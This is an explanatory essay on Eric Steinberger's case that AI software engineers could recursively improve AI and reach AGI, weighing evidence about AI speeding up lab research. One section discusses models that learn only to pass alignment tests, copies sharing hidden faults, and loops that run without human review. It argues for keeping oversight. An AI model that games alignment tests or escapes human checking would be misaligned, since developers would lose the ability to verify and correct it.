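# Eric Steinberger's argument that automating software engineering leads to AGI

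## Who Eric Steinberger is and what he argues

Eric Steinberger is an AI researcher from Vienna and the co-founder and chief executive of Magic, a San Francisco company that trains its own AI models to write software. He argues that automating software engineering is a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though he gives no exact test for when a system would qualify. He reasons that a model good enough to replace software engineers could do the work of the lab that built it, including research on better models and on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The better model would then do the next round of research. This loop is usually called recursive improvement, and Steinberger wants to run it until it produces AGI.

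### From poker to language models

Steinberger came to AI while looking for something useful to do. He tells the story in *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, an interview with Sonya Huang for the venture firm Sequoia Capital's podcast Training Data. At fourteen he spent about a year on physics, mathematics, biology and medicine, and then came across the idea of a computer system that could do all of them for him. He did not really know how to program, and the first research paper he tried to understand took him two months. A few years later, still at school, he sent a very long email to Johannes Heinrich, a researcher at the AI lab DeepMind, saying he was going to beat the algorithm from Heinrich's doctorate and listing ten ideas that might do it. Heinrich agreed to criticise his work every two weeks for a year.

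The work was in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and reward instead of by copying examples, and was tested on poker. Neither player can see the other's cards, so a good strategy has to mix its moves. Someone who raises only with strong hands soon gives them away. The most successful method at the time, counterfactual regret minimization, has a program play against itself over many rounds. After each round, the program calculates, for every decision, how much more it would have won with each available action, and adds this "regret" to a running total. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, it calls three times in four, raises one time in four and never folds. The average of its strategies over all the rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies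 from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Noam Brown, a leading poker AI researcher, had worked with colleagues on a version of this method that replaced its enormous tables with neural networks. It needed one kind of network to estimate regrets and another to imitate the average strategy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removed the second kind. Steinberger's program keeps every regret network from training and picks one at random at the start of each game, favoring the later ones. This avoids the error that came from imitating the average strategy. The program beat Brown's version in one-on-one play at a large poker variant. Steinberger has since played the result down, saying he spent a couple of years on his paper while Brown spent about three months on his.

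By then he was an undergraduate at Cambridge. Brown got in touch, and Steinberger worked with him part time for about two years at Facebook AI Research (FAIR). One of their joint papers shows how much this kind of learning depended on the tidiness of games. Earlier neural methods did well only with an exact simulator, which let the program try several actions at the same decision point. *DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) tried only one action at each decision, and trained a further network to predict how the actions would turn out, which reduced the noise in the program's estimates. This was a step towards messier settings, but they still tested it on two kinds of poker, where the rules are fixed, the score is exact and a program can play as many hands as needed.

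In 2019 Steinberger also co-founded ClimateScience, a nonprofit that teaches children about climate change. He tried for three months to combine it with FAIR and his degree, then dropped out of Cambridge. He told Sequoia Capital that he would never have started anything else if he had thought AGI was close. When he concluded that it was "not 20 years away", he went back to AI, and in 2022 he founded Magic with Sebastian De Ro. De Ro, an Austrian entrepreneur who had helped with the code for the 2019 poker paper, became chief technology officer.

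Language models, especially models of code, had changed Steinberger's mind. A language model gets much of its ability from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text and code. People have written about nearly everything, so the model gains some competence in nearly every domain. Steinberger said RL, by contrast, had been producing strong results for ten years, but in restricted domains. He proposed combining the two: "we should just take LMs and make them do the RL stuff". He pictured a chart with the strength of RL on one axis and the breadth of language models on the other, and wanted a system in the top right corner.

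This argument gives a reason to try, but little reason to expect success. A poker program gets an exact score after every hand, but most intellectual work provides no such score, so it was unclear whether RL would work as well there. Steinberger acknowledged in the same interview that no public recipe for combining the two had yet succeeded, and said that even the crude method of generating many answers and keeping the best was "not terrible". The general direction has held up well since. By September 2026, Magic was comparing its early RL results in mathematics with those of eleven models from other developers, and assumed that those developers had used far more computing power for RL than it had.

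He keeps the remaining obstacles on what he calls his AGI to-do list. In about 2017, while he was still in high school, a conference invited him to present a version of it. He says that version was wrong, and that he was sure of this at the time. He had no approach to one entry, which was getting a model to reason outside a narrow domain. Language models gave him one, and the list turned from a research agenda into a plan he thought he could carry out, with the details of algorithms and efficiency still to settle. By 2024 he counted much of it as finished, including getting models to handle images as well as text, take in long documents, and run at reasonable cost.

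He has shown the list to Sequoia, an investor in Magic, but named only some of its entries in the interview. He warned Huang that it might still be wrong: "Until we have AGI, it is a hypothetical AGI to-do list." She then remarked that the research field seemed to be tracking it closely. His caution seems right, because such a list can contain only the obstacles its author has noticed, and overcoming most of them is little evidence of how many he has missed.

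### The argument in four premises

Steinberger makes his case in conversation, with the steps scattered over an hour of talk. Put in order, they come to four premises:

1. A model that is a great software engineer can do every job in an AI lab.
2. Copies of that model can then improve both AI models and alignment, without being limited by the number of skilled people.
3. The main thing missing is long-horizon reliability, which RL and inference-time compute can supply.
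4. The compute required is within reach of a small company that owns its models.

Premise 1 began as a remark about Magic itself, a small company with a staff of 23 in August 2024. Steinberger told Sequoia Capital that if the model is a great software engineer, it should be able to do everyone's job at the company, so a model that can build AGI comes as part of the commercial product. This is why he describes an AI software engineer as the "minimum viable AGI".

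Steinberger's second premise is that there are few researchers like Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. With a Shazeer on his computer, he said, he could start a million copies, "and maybe alignment would just be solved". He immediately added that he was simplifying a great deal and being very idealistic. In his more sober version, a lab automates its own work and then pays for a cluster of machines to do what its staff would have done the following week. The speed of the loop would then depend on how much computing power the lab could pay for, rather than on its staff.

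Long-horizon reliability, in premise 3, means finishing long tasks of many steps correctly, without a person checking the work. Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem, rather than during training. The two are connected because language models write one token (a word fragment) at a time. Steinberger pointed out that someone proving a theorem or writing a large program gives some words more thought than others, and said a model should be able to spend a million times the usual resources on a token that matters. He called finding productive ways to do this "probably the last big problem". He was drawing on his own background, since programs for games such as poker and Go had long played better when given more computing time.

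Steinberger would rather spend a billion dollars on pretraining and a little more on inference than ten billion on pretraining alone. Premise 4 rests partly on that preference and partly on his claim that what matters is how much AGI costs to build, so a rival with far more hardware gains little over a company that already has enough. He put the cost of building AGI well below $100 billion, and conceded that Magic will not have the money if it turns out to be $100 billion. Ownership matters to his argument because he expects any firm that sells access to a powerful model to build the most lucrative products itself, leaving its customers with nothing to sell.

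These premises can fail separately. The first two make up the loop. If Steinberger is wrong about what is missing, the loop may start later than he hopes, or start from some other advance. If only premise 4 is wrong, his approach could still lead to AGI, but a bigger company would be the one to build it. Magic's success or failure is therefore weak evidence for or against the argument as a whole.

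### How the argument developed, 2023 to 2026

Magic publicly named AGI as its goal before it explained how it would get there. Venture Capital Access Online's *Magic.dev Raises $28 Million To Build AI Software Engineer* (2023) is a funding announcement from February 2023 in which Steinberger talks about accelerating science, software turning from a tool into a colleague, and the shortage of engineers. AGI comes up only in the company description at the end, which calls Magic a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) "dedicated to building and safely deploying aligned, superhuman AGI". The announcement doesn't mention models that improve models. Tech.eu's *CapitalG makes series A bet on Austrian/British AI assistant startup Magic.dev* (2023) likewise treated general AI as a long-term ambition, well beyond the programming assistant Magic was then building.

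Three months later, on 17 May 2023, Steinberger spoke with the investor Jason Calacanis in a 57-minute episode of the podcast This Week in Startups, *Magic.dev CEO Eric Steinberger on making developers bionic* (2023). The episode's description lists reinforcement learning and the regulation of AI among the subjects. So he was already discussing reinforcement learning in public in connection with the company more than a year before the fullest statement of his argument.

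That statement dates from late summer 2024. On 29 August, Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) presented a model with an exceptionally large context window, which is the amount of text or code a model can take into account at once. Magic added that pretraining "only goes so far" and that inference-time compute was the next frontier. Its stated goal, more modest than AGI, was for a customer to be able to spend $100 and ten minutes on a request and reliably get the code for an entire feature.

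No Priors released *Building toward a bright post-AGI future with Eric Steinberger from Magic.dev* (2024) the next day. The interviewers were Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, and Gil had invested in Magic. In No Priors' chapter list, "Building a path toward AGI" comes directly before "Defining what is enough compute for AGI", and these are the subjects of premises 3 and 4. The Training Data interview followed on 10 September and contains all four premises. Most of it was recorded earlier, since Steinberger says in it that he cannot yet reveal how much Magic has raised, a figure the company published on 29 August. He returns at the end to discuss the announcement.

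Magic has since put the first two premises into its mission statement. In an undated job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, the company says the most promising path to safe AGI is to automate research and code generation in order to improve models and "solve alignment more reliably than humans can alone". It lists four technical components of its approach: pretraining at the largest scale, RL for specific domains, very long context, and inference-time compute.

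The most recent version of the argument is in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which the company published on 8 September 2026 under the name of the whole team. Magic still puts code first and the automation of AI research directly after it, and it still trains its own models with a very small staff. But its list of ingredients is shorter. Magic now believes that pretraining, long context and "agentic" RL (RL on tasks where a model takes many actions by itself) are sufficient for superhuman coding agents and for automating AI research and development. This claim is more confident than "probably the last big problem", but narrower, because it stops at automated research and leaves the last step to AGI unstated.

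Inference-time compute is no longer on the list, but Magic seems to have changed its terminology rather than its view. Its RL test on mathematics problems allowed the model up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, which is a use of inference-time compute. The new emphasis on pretraining is a real change, because in 2024 Magic presented pretraining as the approach with limits. In 2026 it reported that its first attempts at larger pretraining runs had kept failing, in many different ways, and that it had gone back to build a stable foundation.

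Magic's case for premise 4 has also changed. In 2024 the company expected to scale up to tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips. Two years later it wrote that it did not yet have 100,000 chips and that this left "only one way: algorithmic efficiency". Having enough compute now depends on getting more out of each chip, rather than mainly on raising enough money as before.

Magic is still working on premise 3. The company calls its pretraining and long-context work quite mature and says long-horizon RL comes next. The problems it is working on include exploration (getting a model to try approaches that might succeed) and credit assignment (working out which of many steps earned the reward). Both get harder as tasks get longer. Magic also now lists alignment training among its current research problems and plans a policy on safety requirements during RL training, neither of which was part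 of the remark about a million Shazeers. This means it is not leaving alignment entirely to the models it hopes to build.

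## Why he puts coding first, and how AI would improve itself

### The subset argument

Steinberger starts with code because, he argues, a great software engineer could do everyone's job at Magic, which is building AGI. He told Sequoia Capital that a model that can build AGI is "a subset" of automated software engineering.

His phrase "minimum viable AGI" plays on "minimum viable product," the startup term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. An AI software engineer would lack much of what people expect of AGI, but it could go on to build the rest. Steinberger thinks Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is great, but "just not interesting from an AGI perspective" if models will soon be able to code themselves. A coding model could write a video generator whenever somebody wanted one, but not the other way around. Video would also need a separate team, and he says that skipping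 such projects is part of why Magic can stay small. This argument works only if a model can learn everything AI research requires without video, which seems plausible for a job done at a keyboard.

Poolside, another company that trains its own coding models, also argues for code first, but its founders put more weight on how a model learns. A computer can run and test a program, so code gives RL an easy, automatic score, much as poker did. Steinberger puts code first because of what the finished model could do.

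His deduction depends heavily on what "great software engineer" means. If it means someone who turns a clear specification into working code, the first step is false, because people at Magic also decide which ideas to try and work out why a training run failed. Steinberger clearly intends a wider meaning. He wants talking to the model to feel like talking to his best engineer, who discusses the problem with him, is almost always right, and then writes the code. If the term covers everything Magic's engineers do, the first step is true almost by definition. But then automating software engineering includes automating AI research, and a model could sell very well as a programmer while falling far short of that.

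The two meanings are closer at an AI lab than in most places. Steinberger finds it "kind of crazy" that some researchers he interviews couldn't implement a language model, and he admires Noam Shazeer partly for being able to build the whole system alone.

The deduction has another gap. At best, it shows that the model could do what Magic's staff can do, and they haven't built AGI yet. It also has to assume that they would succeed given enough time, which many fast copies of the model would then shorten. Steinberger believes something like this, since he thinks the field would very probably reach something everyone would call AGI even if research stopped and companies only built on the ideas they already had.

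### How the loop would run

The research process Magic described in September 2026 is a fair example of the work a model would have to take over. To test a change to the model, the training data or the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model as it learns), Magic trains three models, the largest with 100 times the compute of the smallest, and fits a curve to the results. It keeps the change if the curve suggests it would help at full scale. Magic tries its recipe at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and does a full run every few months.

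With a model doing the work, the loop would go roughly like this:

1. The model proposes a change and writes the code for it.
2. It trains the small test models, fixes whatever breaks and reads the results.
3. It combines the changes that look likely to help at scale.
4. A person approves the money for a large training run. Steinberger calls this pressing "yes" on "the money button".
5. The new model replaces the old one and starts again at step 1.

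The obvious objection is that research is more than coding. A formula known in computing as Amdahl's law shows how much this matters:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of research time that AI automates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and half of that is coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those five weeks shrink to half a week, the project takes five and a half weeks, and the speed-up is about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other five weeks of work would remain. If AI instead makes nine of the ten weeks of work ten times faster, the speed-up is about 5.3.

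Steinberger's reply follows from the subset argument, in which the model does the whole job, so p is close to 1 and the overall speed-up is close to s. This works only if nothing else slows the research down, and two things might.

One constraint is compute. A training run takes about as long whoever wrote the code, and a lab has a limited number of chips for experiments. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a simple model of this constraint on her own blog. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats labor and experiment compute as equally important, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of their product. With compute fixed, ten times the labor gives about 3.2 times the pace, and doubling the pace takes four times the labor. This model is more favorable to Steinberger's argument than Amdahl's law with p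 at one half, because it sets no ceiling on the pace. Extra labor can still help when compute is fixed, for instance by letting researchers plan each experiment more carefully. But the pace grows much more slowly than the number of copies of the AI.

Steinberger raised the other one himself. He thinks most good research ideas are synthesis, meaning new combinations of old ones, but that the best also contain "leaps", which have no precedent. His example is the transformer. Attention, stacked blocks and residual connections already existed, but getting them to work together also took some new ideas. He describes his own recipe for AGI as mostly synthesis, which helps his case because a model that has read every paper ought to be good at combining their ideas.

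Steinberger's comments about researchers he admires support his argument less. He praises Noam Brown for picking the right problems and making bets before they are obviously right, and he says Shazeer "sort of just knows" that an idea will work. These talents for choosing experiments become more valuable when code is easy to produce and compute is scarce.

### Evidence from the large labs

By late 2026 there was some evidence about whether such a loop had started. The people who produced and debated this evidence were discussing AI research in general, not responding to Steinberger, but his second premise is a version of the claim they were trying to test.

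The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on model performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

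The estimate is imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

If the estimate is about right, limits on compute greatly reduce the gain from faster research. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so Cotra reckons that doubling the overall pace of progress through software alone requires finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labor in her square-root model. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so her guess for the present rises to about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about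 twelve times. Even on a favorable reading of the evidence, then, models improve only twice as fast when researchers work ten times faster.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that is still running. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of RL. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from RL a year later. METR partly allows for this in its estimate by giving other factors the larger role in late 2025 and AI assistance the larger role now. But METR's reasons for that judgment are redacted, so outsiders can't settle the question.

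OpenAI's figures raise a similar problem. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. They call the acceleration "very striking" and discuss what further data would help interpret it. The figures alone can't show whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

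One commenter, gw (2026), thinks human research produced the recent rapid improvement in OpenAI's models. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused compute available. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that any other explanation has to do better. The data fit it well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved very quickly. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

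I therefore think the Anthropic study is better evidence for the loop than the loss curve is, but neither is strong evidence.

A doubling of pace also doesn't show whether the loop could keep accelerating without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the link from models to labor is much stronger than he had believed. They also rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because Anthropic doubled its pace without hitting one. He still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later.

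One way this could happen is that some methods pay off only in very large training runs. Magic saw a version of this problem when it found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. A lab with a fixed number of chips would eventually run short of gains from methods that need larger runs, so its past progress, made while compute was growing, overstates what it could do on software alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

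Real research is also messier than most benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, comparing extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. This gap matters for the subset argument because that argument is about AI doing everyone's actual job.

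### Could automated engineers improve the data?

Steinberger talks mostly about models and code, but a lot of progress has come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to measure how much. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different pairings, such as an old recipe with new data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

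Newer data let a model reach the same score with 12.0 times less compute, and newer recipes with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so a lab could get one without the other.

These models were very small. The largest runs used about 10^19 arithmetic operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Magic used for its latest full-scale run. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models, which have room to absorb a lot of poor text along with the good. They also think their measure understates the value of research on model design, whose main contribution was to make huge training runs possible.

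Even if data is as important as their figures suggest, this need not hurt Steinberger's argument, because improving data is largely a software job. In 2019 a typical public collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the people building such collections were training classifiers to predict which pages would make a model better. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. They would be proposing and testing changes, as in steps 1 and 2 of the loop, and using compute in the same way. The supply of data is a harder limit, because nobody is producing another body of text the size of the internet, and Patel and Han didn't test whether AI-written text can make up for that.

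### Would the copies solve alignment?

Steinberger wants the loop to improve alignment along with the models. He meant his million Shazeers to solve alignment, and Magic says in its mission statement that automated research can do so more reliably than people alone. This is a reasonable view, because skilled alignment researchers are scarce and much of their work is programming, such as building tests, training models in different ways and comparing how they behave.

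Somebody has to check this work, which is difficult because the systems doing it are not yet known to be aligned. When a model proposes a better optimizer, researchers can soon tell whether it works by measuring the loss on unseen text, but there is no equally good measure of alignment. A model that behaves well in every test may have learned to do what its developers intend, or only to pass the tests. If the model designing a test has the fault that the test should detect, a good result means little. Using more copies of the model to check the work doesn't help much, because they are likely to share the fault.

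This problem is easy to miss in the Shazeer example because a lab could decide to trust Shazeer based on his long record. A model with his skill would not have that record, so the example assumes much of what the copies are supposed to achieve.

There is also some evidence that models are still weak at this kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models for METR on tasks relevant to automating AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may soon be out of date, but they suggest that the loop could speed up capability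 research well before it helps much with alignment.

Steinberger knows about the checking problem. Right after the remark about a million Shazeers, he offered to turn the interview into "a scalable oversight podcast". Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check, often with help from other AI systems. The conversation moved on to Magic's product, and he didn't say which method he had in mind.

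But he wants customers of that product to be able to use the model's code without reviewing it. That would be a good feature in a programming tool, but skipping review in the self-improvement loop would remove the main safeguard, since a person who approves a budget hasn't necessarily examined the research. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that uncertainty about alignment means developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

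Steinberger hoped for a loop that "isn't bottlenecked by human resources", but oversight is a human bottleneck that a careful lab would keep on purpose. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much this would limit the speedup. If checking takes up a tenth of research time and people can't do it any faster, p, the share of the work that can be sped up, can't rise above 0.9, and the whole process can never go more than ten times faster.

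Magic has a written safety policy, the AGI Readiness Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes it as covering cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy and sustain themselves, and potentially help with biological weapons. Automated AI research is the ability Magic most wants its models to have, and the policy treats it as a danger that would call for strong safeguards. Magic promises to develop detailed tests for these dangers before it deploys frontier coding models, and METR notes that the policy relies on benchmark scores more heavily than most. The policy sets conditions for halting development, but METR doesn't list it among those with conditions for halting deployment. In September 2026, Magic announced an updated version that is to cover deployment gates and alignment research as well as RL training.

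## What he says is missing, and how soon he expects AGI

In 2024 Steinberger thought AI still lacked "general domain long horizon reliability". Language models could attempt almost any task, but tended to go wrong somewhere in a long one.

Long tasks are hard because errors compound. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs correctly, it would have to get 99.99% of the steps right. Mistakes in real work don't always ruin the result, since a programmer who runs the code will notice and fix many of them. But a model that does very well on short questions can still be nearly useless for a week of unsupervised work.

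Steinberger was less certain than the phrase "probably the last big problem" might suggest. When Huang repeated "the last one" in their Sequoia Capital conversation, he replied, "I hope so." He also said that models might become reliable without much extra inference-time compute. He thought that would be "insane", and that the extra compute would help anyway.

### How extra compute buys a better answer

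The crude method he mentioned, best-of-N sampling, shows why more compute can help. A model writes N separate answers and a checker picks the best. If each answer has a chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a single attempt has a 10% chance of being right, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one right answer, and fifty give 99.5%. The effect on long tasks is even larger. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 100-step job about once in 38,000 tries. With four attempts at each step and a perfect checker, it would complete 99% of such jobs.

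Most of the difficulty is then in checking the answers. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers with p at 10%, it accepts 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 69% of the time, however many the model writes. Attempts also aren't really independent, because a model that misunderstands a request once will probably misunderstand it again.

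Reasoning models instead use the extra compute to write out a long chain of working before they answer, in which they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. RL trains them to do this. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, which Noam Brown helped build, on 12 September 2024, two days after Steinberger's interview came out. Steinberger was right about the direction, though he said that everyone was working on it.

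His figure of a million times the usual compute now seems less extravagant. Using that much on one token is roughly like writing a million tokens of reasoning before it, which would cost $40 at the output price of Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic in November 2026.

Customers already pay for a lot of this thinking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements from a firm that tests AI models, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes about 44 minutes and $26.54 per test task. It ranks as the most intelligent of 74 models and the most expensive of 73. Those rankings mix the effect of thinking longer with that of being a better model. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by comparing settings of the same model, and it judges Fable 5.2 worthwhile only at high effort. Longer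 thinking, Steinberger's remedy, does work for at least some kinds of task.

### From assistant to colleague

Steinberger sorts AI products into three tiers. The lowest is useless, the next is an assistant that the user has to micromanage, and the top is more like a colleague. Users tell the colleague what they want and answer questions about it, but never have to point out a bug. He thinks there is hardly any stage between assistant and colleague where person and model are equals, because once the model is more competent, the person only has to give direction.

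Steinberger's practical test is whether the user has to review the code. Huang mentioned that AI agents were scoring about 14% on SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. Steinberger replied that he didn't care about 14%, and wasn't sure that 80% or 90% would be good enough. "Even 96, I don't trust my computer," he said. He wanted at least 99%, and compared the problem to self-driving cars, where the last few failures are the hardest to remove. He added that a coding tool can go on sale sooner than a self-driving car because its user can catch mistakes by reviewing the code.

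Suppose a programmer gives a model 20 tasks a day, five days a week. The last column below assumes that a review takes 15 minutes and catches every failure.

| Success rate | Failures | Skipping review saves time if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | four a day | 1.25 hours |
| 96% | four a week | 6.25 hours |
| 99% | one a week | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | one every ten weeks | 250 hours |

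Because the programmer doesn't know which tasks failed, a 96% success rate still means reviewing all 100 of the week's tasks to find the four bad ones, which takes 25 hours. Reviewing takes just as long at 80%. A better model saves no reviewing time until failures are rare enough to tolerate, and then it saves all of it at once. This is a good reason for Steinberger to treat the two kinds of product as fundamentally different.

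But the table also suggests that the threshold depends on the task. A failure in a throwaway script might take an hour to fix, so 96% is plenty, while a failure in a payment system could take far more than 250 hours. The calculation would also change if a model could flag its doubtful answers, because the programmer could review only those.

Steinberger's own example complicates his standard. He says that when his best engineer at Magic writes code, "someone else reviews it". His standard is presumably that the customer shouldn't have to do the reviewing, which leaves room for another model to do it. That model's mistakes would then limit how reliable the whole system could be.

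### How close the results of 2026 come

By June 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had almost reached the figure Steinberger said he wouldn't trust. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 95.5%. This isn't directly comparable with the 14% of 2024, because Verified is a later selection of SWE-bench tasks that human programmers had screened. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports 65.5% for the closely related Fable 5 on Mercor's own coding test, which includes building and connecting systems. Stronger models have come out since, but the programmer with 20 tasks a day would see between four and five failures a week at the Verified rate, four a day at the Pro rate and seven a day at the rate on Mercor's test.

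All of these tests have a defined task and a way to score the result. Steinberger's standard is stricter, since the user he describes makes a loose request, has no tests ready and doesn't look at the code. Code can also pass its tests and still be hard to maintain.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to his standard in one respect. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

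That is very fast progress, but the best model still fails well over half of the projects. The index covers much more than software, so it is weak evidence of whether a coding model is ready to work without review, and better evidence about the "general domain" part of Steinberger's phrase. Its grading is also strict in one way, because a usable result slightly worse than the professional's counts as a failure.

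Neither kind of score shows whether a model succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Much of the drop comes from errors compounding, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 89% of the time.

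These questions are single exchanges, so they don't measure long-horizon work. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in a trial, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. Still, there is little reason to trust a model with a hundred steps in a row if it can't repeat its success on a simple question.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. This is awkward for Steinberger, who by 2024 considered image handling a solved problem. A model that misreads a picture can reason at length from the wrong facts. The weakness matters less for most programming, but it would matter for a model checking how a web page looks.

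Magic hadn't solved the "last" problem by September 2026, when long-horizon RL was still its next step. It also planned to train agents to keep learning after deployment, which Steinberger hadn't named as a big unsolved problem in the interview. This matters for an AI colleague because a new engineer gradually learns how a company's code works, while a model that doesn't retain what it learns starts afresh on every job. Magic plans to use its long context window to let a model draw on a record of its earlier work. Continued learning may be a second big problem or part of the same one, depending partly on definitions, but the need for it suggests that calling the first problem the "last" one was optimistic.

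### How soon

Steinberger said his end goal was to talk to his computer, go to lunch and come back to find that it had built AGI. When Huang then asked how far off all this was, he declined to give a date but said a "very small number of years". She suggested less than ten, and he said "way less". He also told her to multiply his estimates by one and a half or two, because she had known him since 2022 and had learned to adjust for his optimism.

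They probably recorded most of the interview in spring 2024, because Huang describes SWE-agent, a coding program released that April, as having just come out. If "very small" meant two years, Steinberger's forecast pointed to spring 2026, or to 2027 or 2028 with his own correction. If it meant three, the corrected dates are late 2028 and 2030. He isn't clearly wrong yet, but the forecast is so loose that it would be hard to prove wrong before about 2030.

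The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, makes forecasts that are easier to check. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author with the shortest timeline had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That is a higher bar than what Steinberger calls AGI.

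These dates fall well within his range, so his timeline looks much less eccentric than it did in 2024. The forecasts agree, but nobody knows yet whether they are right. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, and METR's study of Anthropic shows how imprecise such estimates can be.

### The Riemann remark

Steinberger said that if companies built AGI only from the ideas known in 2024, "maybe it couldn't solve Riemann". He meant the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed.

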